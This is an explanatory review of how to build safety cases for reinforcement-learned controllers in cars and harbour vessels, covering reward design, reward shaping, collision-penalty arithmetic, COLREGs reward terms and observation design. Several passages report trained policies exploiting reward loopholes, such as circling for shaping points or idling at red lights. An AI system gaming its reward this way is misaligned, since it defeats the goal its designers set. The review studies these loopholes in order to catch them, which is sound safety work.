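# Assuring learned controllers in autonomous vehicles and vessels: reward design, observation design and explanation as safety evidence

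## Learned controllers and assurance cases: the basic ideas

A controller is the part of a car or ship that decides, moment by moment, how far to turn the wheel or rudder and how hard to brake or push. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, but increasingly they train them instead. A program makes many simulated trips, receives a score for each, and gradually learns behaviour that scores well. The resulting controller can drive or steer competently, but nobody wrote down the rules it follows, which makes it harder to decide whether it may carry passengers. Whoever makes that decision needs an argument, backed by evidence, that the controller is safe enough. Engineers call the written argument an *assurance case*, or safety case.

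### A harbour vessel

In a made-up example, a small harbour vessel must reach a berth 2 km away. A barge is moored beside the direct route, and a ferry crosses the route from the right partway along. Under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a power-driven vessel must give way to another crossing from its starboard (right-hand) side. So the small vessel must slow down or pass behind the ferry, which holds its course.

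Once a second the controller receives an *observation*, which consists of:

- the distance and direction to the berth, and how far the vessel has strayed from its planned route;
- its own speed, heading and rate of turn;
- the range to the nearest object in each of 36 sectors around the hull, from a lidar (a laser rangefinder);
- the ferry's position, course and speed, from AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast these details.

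The controller outputs an *action*, which consists of a rudder angle of up to 35 degrees either way and a thrust setting between full astern and full ahead. Three safety requirements apply.

1. Stay at least 30 m from the moored barge.
2. Give way to the ferry: do not pass ahead of it, and stay at least 150 m away.
3. Keep below 3 metres per second (about 6 knots) in the harbour, and below 0.5 metres per second within 50 m of the berth.

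Real research set-ups look much like this. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) presents a simulator for surface vessels and includes an experiment with a simulated ferry, the milliAmpere. The controller's observation also has 36 lidar readings, along with distances to waypoints, heading, speed, acceleration and the previous actions.

### How trial and error produces a policy

The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) defines it as a function from the current state to the action that maximises expected future reward. This definition describes the best possible policy, but an untrained policy is also a function from states to actions, just one that chooses badly. In practice the policy is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands or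 millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training the weights are more or less random, so the vessel wanders about.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) improves a policy by trial and error. The policy receives an observation and outputs an action, the simulator moves the vessel forward one step, and a *reward function* scores that step. This cycle repeats until the trip, called an episode, ends. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a vessel this way for congested coastal waters. Their policy chooses among eighteen headings and receives rewards for progress towards the goal and heavy penalties for collisions and for crossing boundaries. An episode ends when the vessel reaches the goal, collides, or runs out of steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

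Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Cui and colleagues use, lets a score at the end of a trip change a rudder command in the middle of it. For each action, PPO estimates an *advantage* A, which is how much better things went after that action than they usually go from such a situation. It then adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. It does this by maximising the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and "clip" holds ρ inside a narrow band around 1. Once a good action has become more probable by the factor 1+ε, raising its probability further adds nothing to this average, which limits how much one lucky batch of trips can change the policy.

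This training takes many trips. *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a full training run of 60 million steps in about half an hour on a single graphics card. At top speed, the harbour vessel needs about 670 one-second steps to cover its 2 km, so 60 million steps would amount to roughly 90,000 trips. Nobody could run that many trips in a real harbour, especially since the early ones end in collisions with the barge.

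A good return is not the same thing as safe behaviour. The milliAmpere policy earned +500 for reaching the final goal and −100 for a collision. In one test it reached the goal in 57.2% of episodes and collided in 42.8%. Those two terms alone average out at about +243 per episode, a healthy positive number for a ferry that hits something on more than two trips in five. (The test was harsh. Most of the collisions involved obstacles that appeared close by or right in front of the vessel, which had only forward thrust and no room to turn.)

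### What a reviewer can read

A hand-written controller for the harbour vessel would contain a rule such as "if the ferry is to starboard and its predicted closest approach is under 150 m, cut thrust and turn to pass behind it". A reviewer can compare that rule with requirement 2, check the distance, and ask what happens if the AIS signal drops out. Classical steering methods can be reviewed in the same way. A PID controller computes the rudder angle from the current heading error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Model predictive control uses equations of the vessel's motion to plan a short way ahead, and picks the plan that minimises an objective function.

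One reason to replace hand-written rules with learned controllers is that the rules handle complex situations poorly. Cui and colleagues note that rule-based versions of the COLREGs have dominated autonomous navigation and behave in ways people can interpret, but that the rules become ambiguous when several vessels meet at once and cope badly with a mixture of ships and fixed structures. The vessel then becomes indecisive or overly cautious. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a similar problem on roads, where engineers may spend years adding special cases for rare situations that human drivers handle without much thought. Line-by-line review also becomes less reassuring as the code grows.

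The learned policy has no line about the ferry, and the vessel's response to it depends on all the weights together. Ellis and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that an agent has learned to go to the goal square on a grid, when it has really learned to go to a green square. A harbour policy could go wrong in the same way. If the simulated ferry always crossed at the 900 m mark, the policy could learn to slow down at 900 m whether or not a ferry was there. It would still slow down for the ferry on every simulated trip, so its test results would look perfect. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, describe the general difficulty as assuring that a system made a safe decision for the right reasons.

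### The assurance case

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". One can therefore argue only that a vessel is safe enough for a stated job under stated conditions. For automated vehicles, engineers call those conditions the *operational design domain* (ODD).

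For the harbour vessel, a very small case with three levels might run as follows.

- Top claim: the vessel is acceptably safe on the 2 km route to its berth, in daylight, in wind below 10 metres per second, with no more than one ferry crossing.
  - Sub-claim A: the developers built the controller to meet the three requirements.
    - Evidence: a table that traces each requirement to a term in the reward function; a review of whether the ferry's position reaches the policy in time; a record of the situations in the training simulator.
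  - Sub-claim B: the finished controller meets the three requirements on this route.
    - Evidence: results from 10,000 simulated trips in situations outside the training set; logs of supervised trips in the real harbour; tests of a *run-time limiter*, a separate and simpler component that overrides the policy when its action would break a safety rule.

Real assurance cases are far bigger. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a preliminary case for surveillance on airport surfaces that filled 200 pages. Researchers often draw the argument as a diagram of linked boxes, usually in the notation that SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines, while much of industry writes plain prose. In either form, the links between the levels need as much scrutiny as the evidence at the bottom. The 10,000 simulated trips support sub-claim B only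 if the simulated ferry moves like the real one. Practitioners call a gap in this kind of support an *assurance deficit*.

Sub-claim A rests on evidence about how the developers built the system, and sub-claim B rests on evidence about how the system behaves. The two kinds of evidence can miss different problems. Even if a reward function matches the requirements term by term, training can still produce a poor policy because the simulator was crude or the training stopped too early. A system can also pass its tests and later have an accident in a combination of wind and ferry traffic that the tests didn't cover.

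An explanation of the trained policy, such as a chart of which readings most influenced the turn, doesn't fit neatly into either group. It concerns the finished product, but it is meant to show what produces the product's behaviour. Ellis and colleagues draw another distinction that helps here, between white-box techniques, which need a model of the system or its source code, and black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs. They consider white-box techniques better for single components and black-box techniques often better for whole systems.

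### Where learned control is in use

Companies use "AI" to describe two different jobs. *Learned perception* turns camera, radar or lidar data into statements such as "ferry, 400 m, bearing 040". *Learned planning and control* decides what to do about the ferry. A vehicle can have learned perception while a hand-written controller makes every decision.

Learned planners now drive paying passengers on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training its driver by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions. By August 2026 the company counted more than 200 million miles with no human driving. Tesla went further in removing hand-written code. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of C++ with a single neural network running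 from camera input to steering and braking, a design known as *end-to-end*. The change reached highway driving only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In the version for private owners, the driver must still supervise. Wayve and Uber began supervised rides in London on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that 15 vehicles are authorised and that an operator briefly took back control near Big Ben during a demonstration two days earlier.

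Most of these driving policies do not come from trial and error alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method in which the network first learns to imitate human drivers, then trains with reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous situations. An assurance case that documented the reward function but not the human driving data would leave out the source of much of the behaviour.

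Learned controllers have less of a track record at sea. In one trial, companies in the shipping group NYK (2020) demonstrated AI collision avoidance in Osaka Bay, as part of a project built around deep reinforcement learning. In another, Cui and colleagues moved their policy directly from simulation to a 17-ton uncrewed vessel in congested open water, and they believe this was the first success at that scale. The commercial product with the strongest credentials is HiNAS Control from the Korean firm Avikus, which has passed 500 orders. Payne (2026), in *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified*, reported that it received type approval in April 2026 from DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that checks ships against technical standards). The system detects other vessels and steers to avoid them in line with the COLREGs. Avikus markets it as AI-powered but did not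 specify in its announcement of the approval whether a learned policy or a set of written rules chooses the manoeuvre, so the 500 orders should not be counted as orders for learned control. In *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, Avikus also tells customers that a certified officer must always be on the bridge.

### Where to put the effort

Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that safety cases for RL components are hard to construct. Suppose the builders of the harbour vessel have a limited budget for this work. Some engineers would spend it on the reward function, on the grounds that training produces whatever behaviour is rewarded. Others would start with the observations, since no reward function can correct a ferry position that arrives ten seconds late. Others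 would leave the design alone and study the trained policy with a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of why it acted as it did, produced by a separate method. People who distrust all three approaches would test the behaviour hard and put a limiter on it. The builders could also combine everything in one argument using AMLAS-RL, the stage-by-stage method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Hardly anyone would discard the other kinds of evidence entirely, but they disagree about which kind a safety case should mainly rely on.

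That disagreement involves two disputes. One is whether explanations are reliable evidence at all. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that robust assurance calls for more explainable learned systems. The problem is *fidelity*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the policy computes. If a chart shows the ferry as the reason for slowing down when the policy was responding to the 900 m mark, the chart does harm because it removes a doubt that the reviewer was right to have.

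The other is whether an approver needs to see inside the controller. "You can’t build trust with a black box" is one of the lessons in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) the company warns of the risks in its competitors' single end-to-end systems. Yet Waymo's remedy is a separate onboard layer, also AI-based, that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, rather than a network that people can read. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, accepts the description of his system as one giant network from sensors to motion, and wants to support it with a "behavioral safety case". Neither company is neutral, since each is selling the design it defends. An official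 applying the UN driving regulation or the MASS Code for autonomous ships has to decide whether to ask a manufacturer for the reward code and the network itself, or for the test results.

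## The case for starting with the reward function

Training optimises the policy only for average return. The harbour vessel's engineers may have written three careful safety requirements, but if they left the speed limit of 3 metres per second out of the reward function, nothing in training pushes the policy to keep to it. People who would spend the assurance budget on the reward therefore regard the reward function as the real safety specification and the requirements document as a record of what the engineers hoped for.

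The reward is also much easier to review than the policy. It usually fits on half a page, and a reviewer can check it by hand before training begins. A better algorithm or more computing power won't correct a mistake in the reward, and a stronger optimiser is, if anything, more likely to exploit it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

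### Reward shaping

Suppose the reward function gives +100 for reaching the berth and zero for everything else. An untrained controller almost never reaches a berth 2 km away, so nearly every trip scores zero and gives it nothing to learn from. The usual fix is *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to the outcome, such as getting closer to the berth.

Careless shaping changes which behaviour scores highest. Suppose the builders add +1 for every 100 m that the vessel moves towards the berth, with no penalty for moving away. Going straight to the berth earns 20 of these points. A vessel that repeatedly runs 100 m towards the berth and 100 m back earns one point per lap. At 3 metres per second a lap takes 67 seconds, so an hour of laps earns about 54 points. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose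 of the score. Knox and colleagues prefer the term "loophole", because "hacking" implies that the policy is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that closes this loophole. The engineers choose a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every state s. Each step from a state s to the next state s' then earns the extra reward

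F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number at or just below 1 by which training shrinks a reward for each step of delay. For the harbour vessel, take γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the berth divided by 100 m. Closing from 1,000 m to 900 m moves Φ from −10 to −9 and earns −9 − (−10) = +1. Going back out to 1,000 m costs 1. A loop therefore earns nothing, however often the vessel repeats it.

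Over a whole trip the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the engineers also set Φ to zero wherever a trip can end, every trip that starts 2 km out collects exactly +20 in shaping reward, whatever its route. Because every policy receives the same bonus, the shaping can't change how policies rank. Researchers call this property *policy invariance*.

"Wherever a trip can end" includes collisions. A vessel that hits the barge 1,000 m from the berth has collected +10 by then, and the formula requires the final step to add the other 10, even though the vessel has crashed. If the engineers omit the final-step reward both in this case and for a vessel that never moves, the shaping alone ranks a halfway crash ten points above staying at the start.

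Researchers call this kind of shaping "safe", but as Knox and colleagues explain, they mean only that it does no harm to learning. If the original reward favoured a dangerous policy, invariant shaping will preserve that preference, so a safety case should use the word carefully.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They devised eight checks for a reward function, which would apply to the harbour vessel as follows.

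1. *Unsafe shaping.* Does any term reward a way of steering instead of a result? If so, does it follow a method with a guarantee, such as the potential-based one?
2. *Preference order.* Take two trips where everyone agrees which is better. Does the better trip have the higher return?
3. *Risk tolerance.* How often can the vessel collide before its average return falls below that of staying moored?
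4. *Loopholes.* Do trained policies show a bad habit that the reward pays for?
5. *Missing attributes.* Does the reward ignore something that matters, such as the wash that rocks moored boats?
6. *Redundant attributes.* Do two terms charge for the same thing, as a collision penalty and a hull-repair penalty would?
7. *Trial-and-error design.* Did the engineers keep adjusting the reward until the policy looked right?
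8. *Incomplete description.* Do the documents give the full reward, the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end a trip?

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, such as rewards for keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, or steering straight at all times. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those thirteen closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed policy invariance. Such shaping goes against advice that the team takes from the standard textbooks: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." One of the papers acknowledged that its racing car failed to take the best line partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

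For the second check, the team compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 shows how this happens. It gave one point per metre gained and, according to Knox and colleagues, deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore lost it no more than the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, plus whatever reward it would have collected on the rest of the trip.

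The other two rewards got the order right but failed the third check. Knox and colleagues worked out the collision rate at which each reward scores driving and staying parked equally, and compared it with human records. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as staying parked. The figures are rough (the team had to assume some trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a video game), but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

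Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed rewards like these, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward designed this way suits one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and nobody knows what behaviour it will produce with others.

### The price of a collision

The third check takes three numbers. Suppose a successful trip by the harbour vessel returns +100, a trip that ends in a collision halfway returns −1,000, and staying moored returns 0. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Sailing is worth exactly as much as staying put when

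100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for each collision. Ten trips of 2 km, plus the 1 km sailed before the crash, make 21 km. So although the penalty is ten times the reward for arriving, this reward function accepts one collision per 21 km.

The 21 km figure is the worst collision record a vessel could have and still score better than one that never sails, and any harbour master would set a stricter limit. It isn't a forecast of the trained vessel's record. Fewer collisions always mean a higher return, so training will push the collision rate down as far as it can.

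To require no more than one collision per million kilometres, the builders need a penalty X of about 50 million, from (X/100 + 0.5) × 2 km = 1,000,000 km. Knox and colleagues suggest that engineers could choose such numbers less arbitrarily by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip were worth $100 and every collision killed one person, the break-even rate would be one collision per 232,000 km, so the million-kilometre requirement is about four times as strict as the official valuation implies.

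A collision penalty of 50 million can stop learning altogether. Early in training the vessel hits something on most trips. Even after it has improved to one collision in 1,000 trips, its average return is still about −50,000, while a vessel that never leaves its mooring averages 0. So the vessel learns to stay moored and gains no experience of barges or ferries. Sailing is better than staying moored only if the vessel collides less than once in about 500,000 trips. In the 90,000 or so trips of a full training run, a vessel that just met the target would have 0.18 collisions on average, which is hardly enough to distinguish it from one several times worse.

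Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and propose a remedy. Engineers keep the full penalty in the true reward but start training with a small collision weight, then raise it to its true value as the policy improves. They could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well. The reduced weight is a form of shaping, and once it is gone the policy learns from the true reward alone. Knox and colleagues suggested this as a research direction and didn't test it. It would suit a safety case well, because the builders could document the risk they accept (the true reward) separately from the training aid (the schedule of weights).

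### A limit instead of a price

With a fixed penalty, engineers name a price for violations and then accept whatever rate of violations follows. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets them name the rate. The reward covers progress, a separate *cost* counts violations, and training looks for the policy π that does best within a limit d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average return and J_C the average cost per trip. The common method folds both into one quantity, J_R − λ(J_C − d), and adjusts the price λ as training goes along. Say the limit is that at most 1% of trips may come within 150 m of the ferry. If 3% of the trips in the latest batch did so, λ goes up and violations hurt more. If only 0.5% did, λ comes down, though never below zero. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a controller of this type, by Jia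 and colleagues, among the many that researchers have trained in CARLA. It also lists a relative of the idea, by Deshpande and colleagues, who trained separate networks for safety and for speed and gave safety priority.

A reviewer can compare a limit of 1% directly with a requirement, but has to do the arithmetic above to interpret a penalty weight. Constrained training also resembles the remedy that Knox and colleagues propose, since λ can start small and grow, but its growth depends on measured violations instead of a schedule.

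Constrained training has its own weaknesses. It can only enforce a limit on something it can measure, and one collision in 500,000 trips is too rare to measure, so engineers would have to limit something more common, such as seconds spent too close to the ferry. The limit also applies to an average, so a vessel could stay within its 1% while breaking the rule every time the wind blows from the west. A limit of zero brings back the problem of a vessel that stays in port, because λ can then rise but never fall. Under the usual mathematical conditions, the policy that training finds is also the best one for a fixed penalty of size λ, so constrained training changes how engineers arrive at the penalty but doesn't remove the need for one.

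### Writing the COLREGs into a reward

The law requires the harbour vessel to give way to the ferry. To turn a duty like this into a reward term, the engineers need code that recognises the type of encounter from bearings and courses, then scores the vessel's response. The terms for the main duties might look like this.

| Duty under the COLREGs | A possible reward term | A number the engineers must choose |
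|---|---|---|
| Crossing, other vessel to starboard: keep out of its way and avoid passing ahead | Penalty for passing ahead; penalty for each second within 150 m | How far in front still counts as "ahead" |
| Meeting head-on: turn to starboard | Penalty for turning to port while the two vessels close | How nearly opposite the courses must be |
| Overtaking: keep clear of the slower vessel | Penalty for each second inside a set distance | When the vessel is past and clear |
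| Other vessel must give way: hold course and speed | Penalty for changing either | When to lift the penalty because the other vessel isn't acting |

The COLREGs leave much of this to the judgement of seafarers. For example, they require action "in ample time", whereas a reward function needs a number of seconds. People who favour starting with the reward see this as an advantage, because a captain can look at the number and object to it. But reward functions share a difficulty that Cui and colleagues found in rule-based controllers. When three vessels meet at once, the penalties for different duties add up, and the weights determine which duty gives way, a choice the engineers may never have considered.

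Knox and colleagues list obeying the law among the things that a driving reward should measure. They classed one paper's bonus for keeping to the right-hand lane as a true goal if local law requires it, and as shaping if not. By that standard, a COLREGs term such as "do not pass ahead of the ferry" belongs in the true reward. A bonus for turning to starboard in every crossing would be shaping, because slowing down can also satisfy the rule.

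Several research groups have trained vessel controllers with reward terms like these. *Navigating the Trade-Offs* (Krautwig, Wans and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller by Sun and colleagues that had the COLREGs in its reward and trained on more than 20,000 configurations, and another by Chen and colleagues that kept at least 69 m from the other vessel in head-on meetings. The paper also mentions action masking, in which the software removes illegal manoeuvres from the options before the policy chooses.

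The reward for their own vessel deliberately had no COLREGs term. In the sample trips they plot with one moving obstacle, the vessel still always dodged to the right, as the rules require in a head-on meeting. It did so because the simulated obstacles came only from ahead or from the right. Someone watching these trips might well have concluded that the vessel had learned to follow the rules. A reviewer who had read the reward function would know that nothing in training required this, and would ask for a test with a ship approaching from the left.

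### Nine sets of weights for one vessel

Krautwig and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, wanted to measure how much the weights in a reward matter. They took a simulated craft about 5 m long and trained it with PPO to cross a circular area 120 m wide. The reward had three parts:

- a course reward at each step, largest when the vessel moves straight towards its target;
- an obstacle penalty at each step, which grows steeply once an obstacle is within about 25 m;
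- +20 for arriving, and −20 for a collision or for leaving the permitted area.

They tried three weights for the obstacle penalty (0.1, 1 and 5) and three for the course reward (0.025, 0.05 and 0.1). They trained an agent for each of the nine pairs in each scenario, for up to 240,000 steps in the simplest scenarios, and then tested each agent on 200 trips. One scenario had one to three fixed buoys as obstacles, another had a single moving vessel, and the last had one fixed obstacle and two moving ones.

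| Obstacle weight | Course weight | Buoys: arrived | Buoys: collided | Mixed: arrived | Mixed: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 99.5% | 0% | 98.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.0% | 0% | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 51.0% | 0% | 96.0% | 0% |
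| 5 | 0.05 | 22.0% | 0% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 0% | 96.5% | 2.5% |

With a single moving vessel every agent arrived on at least 98.5% of trips, partly because many of those trips needed no evasive action.

Among the buoys, only agents with the lowest obstacle weight collided, and agents with the highest weight often failed to arrive. The paper's conclusion attributes this to too much weight on the course, but its results point to the obstacle weight. The agent that arrived on 22% of trips left the permitted area on all the others. The reward function probably explains this. At weight 5, an agent loses about 1.8 points for a single step taken 25 m from a buoy, so eleven such steps lose it as many points as the one-off penalty for leaving. A vessel facing a group of buoys could therefore lose fewer points by leaving the area than by continuing. A reviewer could have found this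 before training by comparing two lines of the formula.

In the mixed scenario, the vessel avoided every collision under the most cautious setting (obstacle weight 5, course weight 0.025), keeping an average of 44 m from obstacles at a mean speed of 0.67 m/s. With the obstacle weight at 0.1 and the same course weight, it averaged 1.40 m/s, passed obstacles at 23 m, and collided on 5% of trips. An operator could use figures like these to choose a trade-off between speed and safety.

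Some rows, however, cannot be explained as a trade-off. At obstacle weight 1, doubling the course weight cut arrivals among the buoys from 99.5% to 67.5%, and doubling it again brought them back to 99%. That drop and recovery does not follow from any sensible theory of the reward. Krautwig and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. The broad pattern for the obstacle weight is believable because it appears in distances and speeds as well as in arrivals, but I would not use any single row of the table as evidence in a safety case.

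### Driving rewards since the review

Reward functions for driving have improved unevenly since 2021. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward terms were often badly formulated, not standardised, and insensitive to the driving context, and it called for a framework to validate rewards. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre, which Knox and colleagues would count as shaping. It also gives separate rewards for progress along the lane and for speed, which the check for redundant attributes would flag.

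*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) follows much more closely the advice to measure outcomes. At each step the car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the trip and deducts one further point. A whole route is worth only 100 points, so the car can't earn more by driving in loops.

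They compared this with the reward from Roach, an older CARLA driving system. Roach rewards the car for matching a "desired" speed computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and wait for the next red. Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policies slowed down as they approached green lights.

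When each update of the weights used 256 steps of experience, the simple reward reached a driving score of 21 out of 100, against 34 for Roach's reward. With 1,024 steps per update, the simple reward rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because the car settled into not driving. After 300 million steps of training, CaRL scored 64. Its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.36 on the benchmark's scale, against 2.42 for Roach. A rule-based planner scored higher, at 73, though it had inside information about the test scenarios.

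CaRL's reward appears to fail the crash check, because a car that crashes halfway collects about 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car collects none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the collision penalty small so that an untrained car would not be punished for setting off. The best possible policy under their reward finishes the route without a collision, so a car trained with it can still drive well. But its builders could not cite the reward as evidence that the car would stay parked when driving was too dangerous. They would need something else to make that decision, such as a rule tied to the operational design domain.

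Other recent projects train by *self-play*, in which a policy drives among copies of itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports policies trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. The policies drove through intersections without collisions in the constructed test scenarios and almost always turned from the correct lane. They also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Reward hacking was therefore still occurring in August 2026, in a project that aims to put its policy on real roads.

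Some self-play systems vary the reward weights from car to car during training and give them to the policy as an input, which produces a mixture of bold and timid drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) observes that this moves the design effort from shaping the reward to choosing the range of weights. A reviewer would then have to check both that range and the weights used on the road.

Language models can now write reward terms too. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) presents a framework built on vision-language models (networks that process both images and text), in which a code-writing agent generates the terms of a driving reward. The paper defines the task as finding the reward whose trained policy scores highest on a separate *fitness function*, which evaluates whole trips. This is close to the trial-and-error design that worried Knox and colleagues, except that a machine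 makes the adjustments. The eight checks apply to a generated reward as they do to any other, but they matter more for the fitness function because it determines which rewards are kept.

### A sound reward and the policy that training finds

The main objection to starting with the reward function is that it ranks every possible policy, but training produces only one, with no guarantee that it ranks near the top. With the same reward, CaRL's driving score was 21 or 38 depending on a technical setting. Krautwig and colleagues also kept the reward fixed when they added wind and waves to the mixed scenario. One agent's collision rate rose from 1.5% to 8.5%, then fell to 1% after another 400 episodes of training in rough conditions.

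*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* offers even stronger evidence for the objection. It compares a simple reward, covering only arrival, collisions and leaving the road, with a complex one that adds terms for comfort and lane-keeping. After up to 100 billion steps of self-play, policies trained with either reward rarely caused collisions among cars that drove as they did, but neither policy coped well with traffic that followed a standard car-following formula. Reviewing the rewards would not have revealed this problem, because it came from the traffic the policies had trained with.

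Defenders of the reward-first approach can accept all of that and agree that sub-claim B, about how the finished controller behaves, needs its own evidence. But a bad reward is a known source of unsafe behaviour that further training tends to make worse. Practice can improve a vessel's poor handling of waves, but it will also make the vessel better at circling if circling earns points. Tests may not expose a fault in the reward, because a car that slows down before a green light, for example, looks careful. Before the first simulated trip, the builders can use three numbers and a line of algebra to find out that their reward makes a collision every 21 km acceptable.

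## The case for designing what the controller observes

Some people would start the assurance work with the observations because a policy responds in the same way to any two situations that produce the same observation, however differently the engineers would score them. For example, a reward can teach a policy to react to a ferry's speed only if something in the observation depends on that speed.

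Suppose the harbour vessel is approaching at about 3 m/s. The ferry is 300 m ahead and 200 m to starboard, moving straight across the route. The engineers gave the policy the ferry's position and course but not its speed.

- If the ferry is doing 6 metres per second, it crosses well ahead. The small vessel can keep its thrust on and pass behind, never coming closer than 179 m.
- If the ferry is doing 2 metres per second, both vessels reach the crossing point after 100 seconds. The small vessel must cut its thrust.

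The vessel can't observe the ferry's speed, so it learns one response for slow and fast ferries alike. Let q be the share of slow ferries among the training encounters that look like this one. Keeping the thrust on incurs a collision penalty C with probability q, and slowing down incurs a delay penalty D every time, so training favours keeping the thrust on whenever qC < D. With C = 1,000 and D = 5, the vessel keeps going if fewer than one ferry in 200 is slow, and otherwise brakes for every ferry. Changing C only changes whether the vessel hits slow ferries or brakes unnecessarily for the others. Adding the ferry's speed to the observation lets it avoid both mistakes.

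A simulated robot arm seems to be a counterexample. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained the arm to reach past two pillars that were missing from its observations. With a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar, it reached the goal without a collision more than 88% of the time, even when Hao widened the pillars from the training radius of 3 cm to 5.5 cm. Without that penalty, the success rate at the largest radius fell below 10%. The pillars stood in nearly the same place in every episode, so the policy could memorize a detour, which was no wider for a wider pillar. A reward can therefore teach a fixed precaution against an unseen hazard, which might be enough for the moored barge but not for a ferry that approaches at different speeds.

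### Choosing the inputs

A lidar can return thousands of ranges in one sweep, and engineers usually reduce them to a few sectors to make learning easier. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* reduces 3,600 ranges to 36 by keeping the shortest in each 10-degree sector. This registers a small buoy as soon as one beam hits it, but it also registers a burst of spray. Gaps can disappear too, since a 10-degree sector is 35 m wide at 200 m. *Feasibility pooling* instead reports how far the vessel could travel within a sector. It preserves usable gaps, but a small object may not register until it is close. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) keeps both the distance and bearing of the nearest object in each sector, which recovers some of the lost detail.

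For moving traffic, the policy needs velocities as well as distances. The observation in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) has eleven numbers, six of which describe the other vessel: its distance, its speed, and the cosine and sine of both its bearing and its relative heading. Cosines and sines give similar values for headings of 359 and 1 degrees. This format covers only one other vessel, so a busy harbour would need a longer list or sectors.

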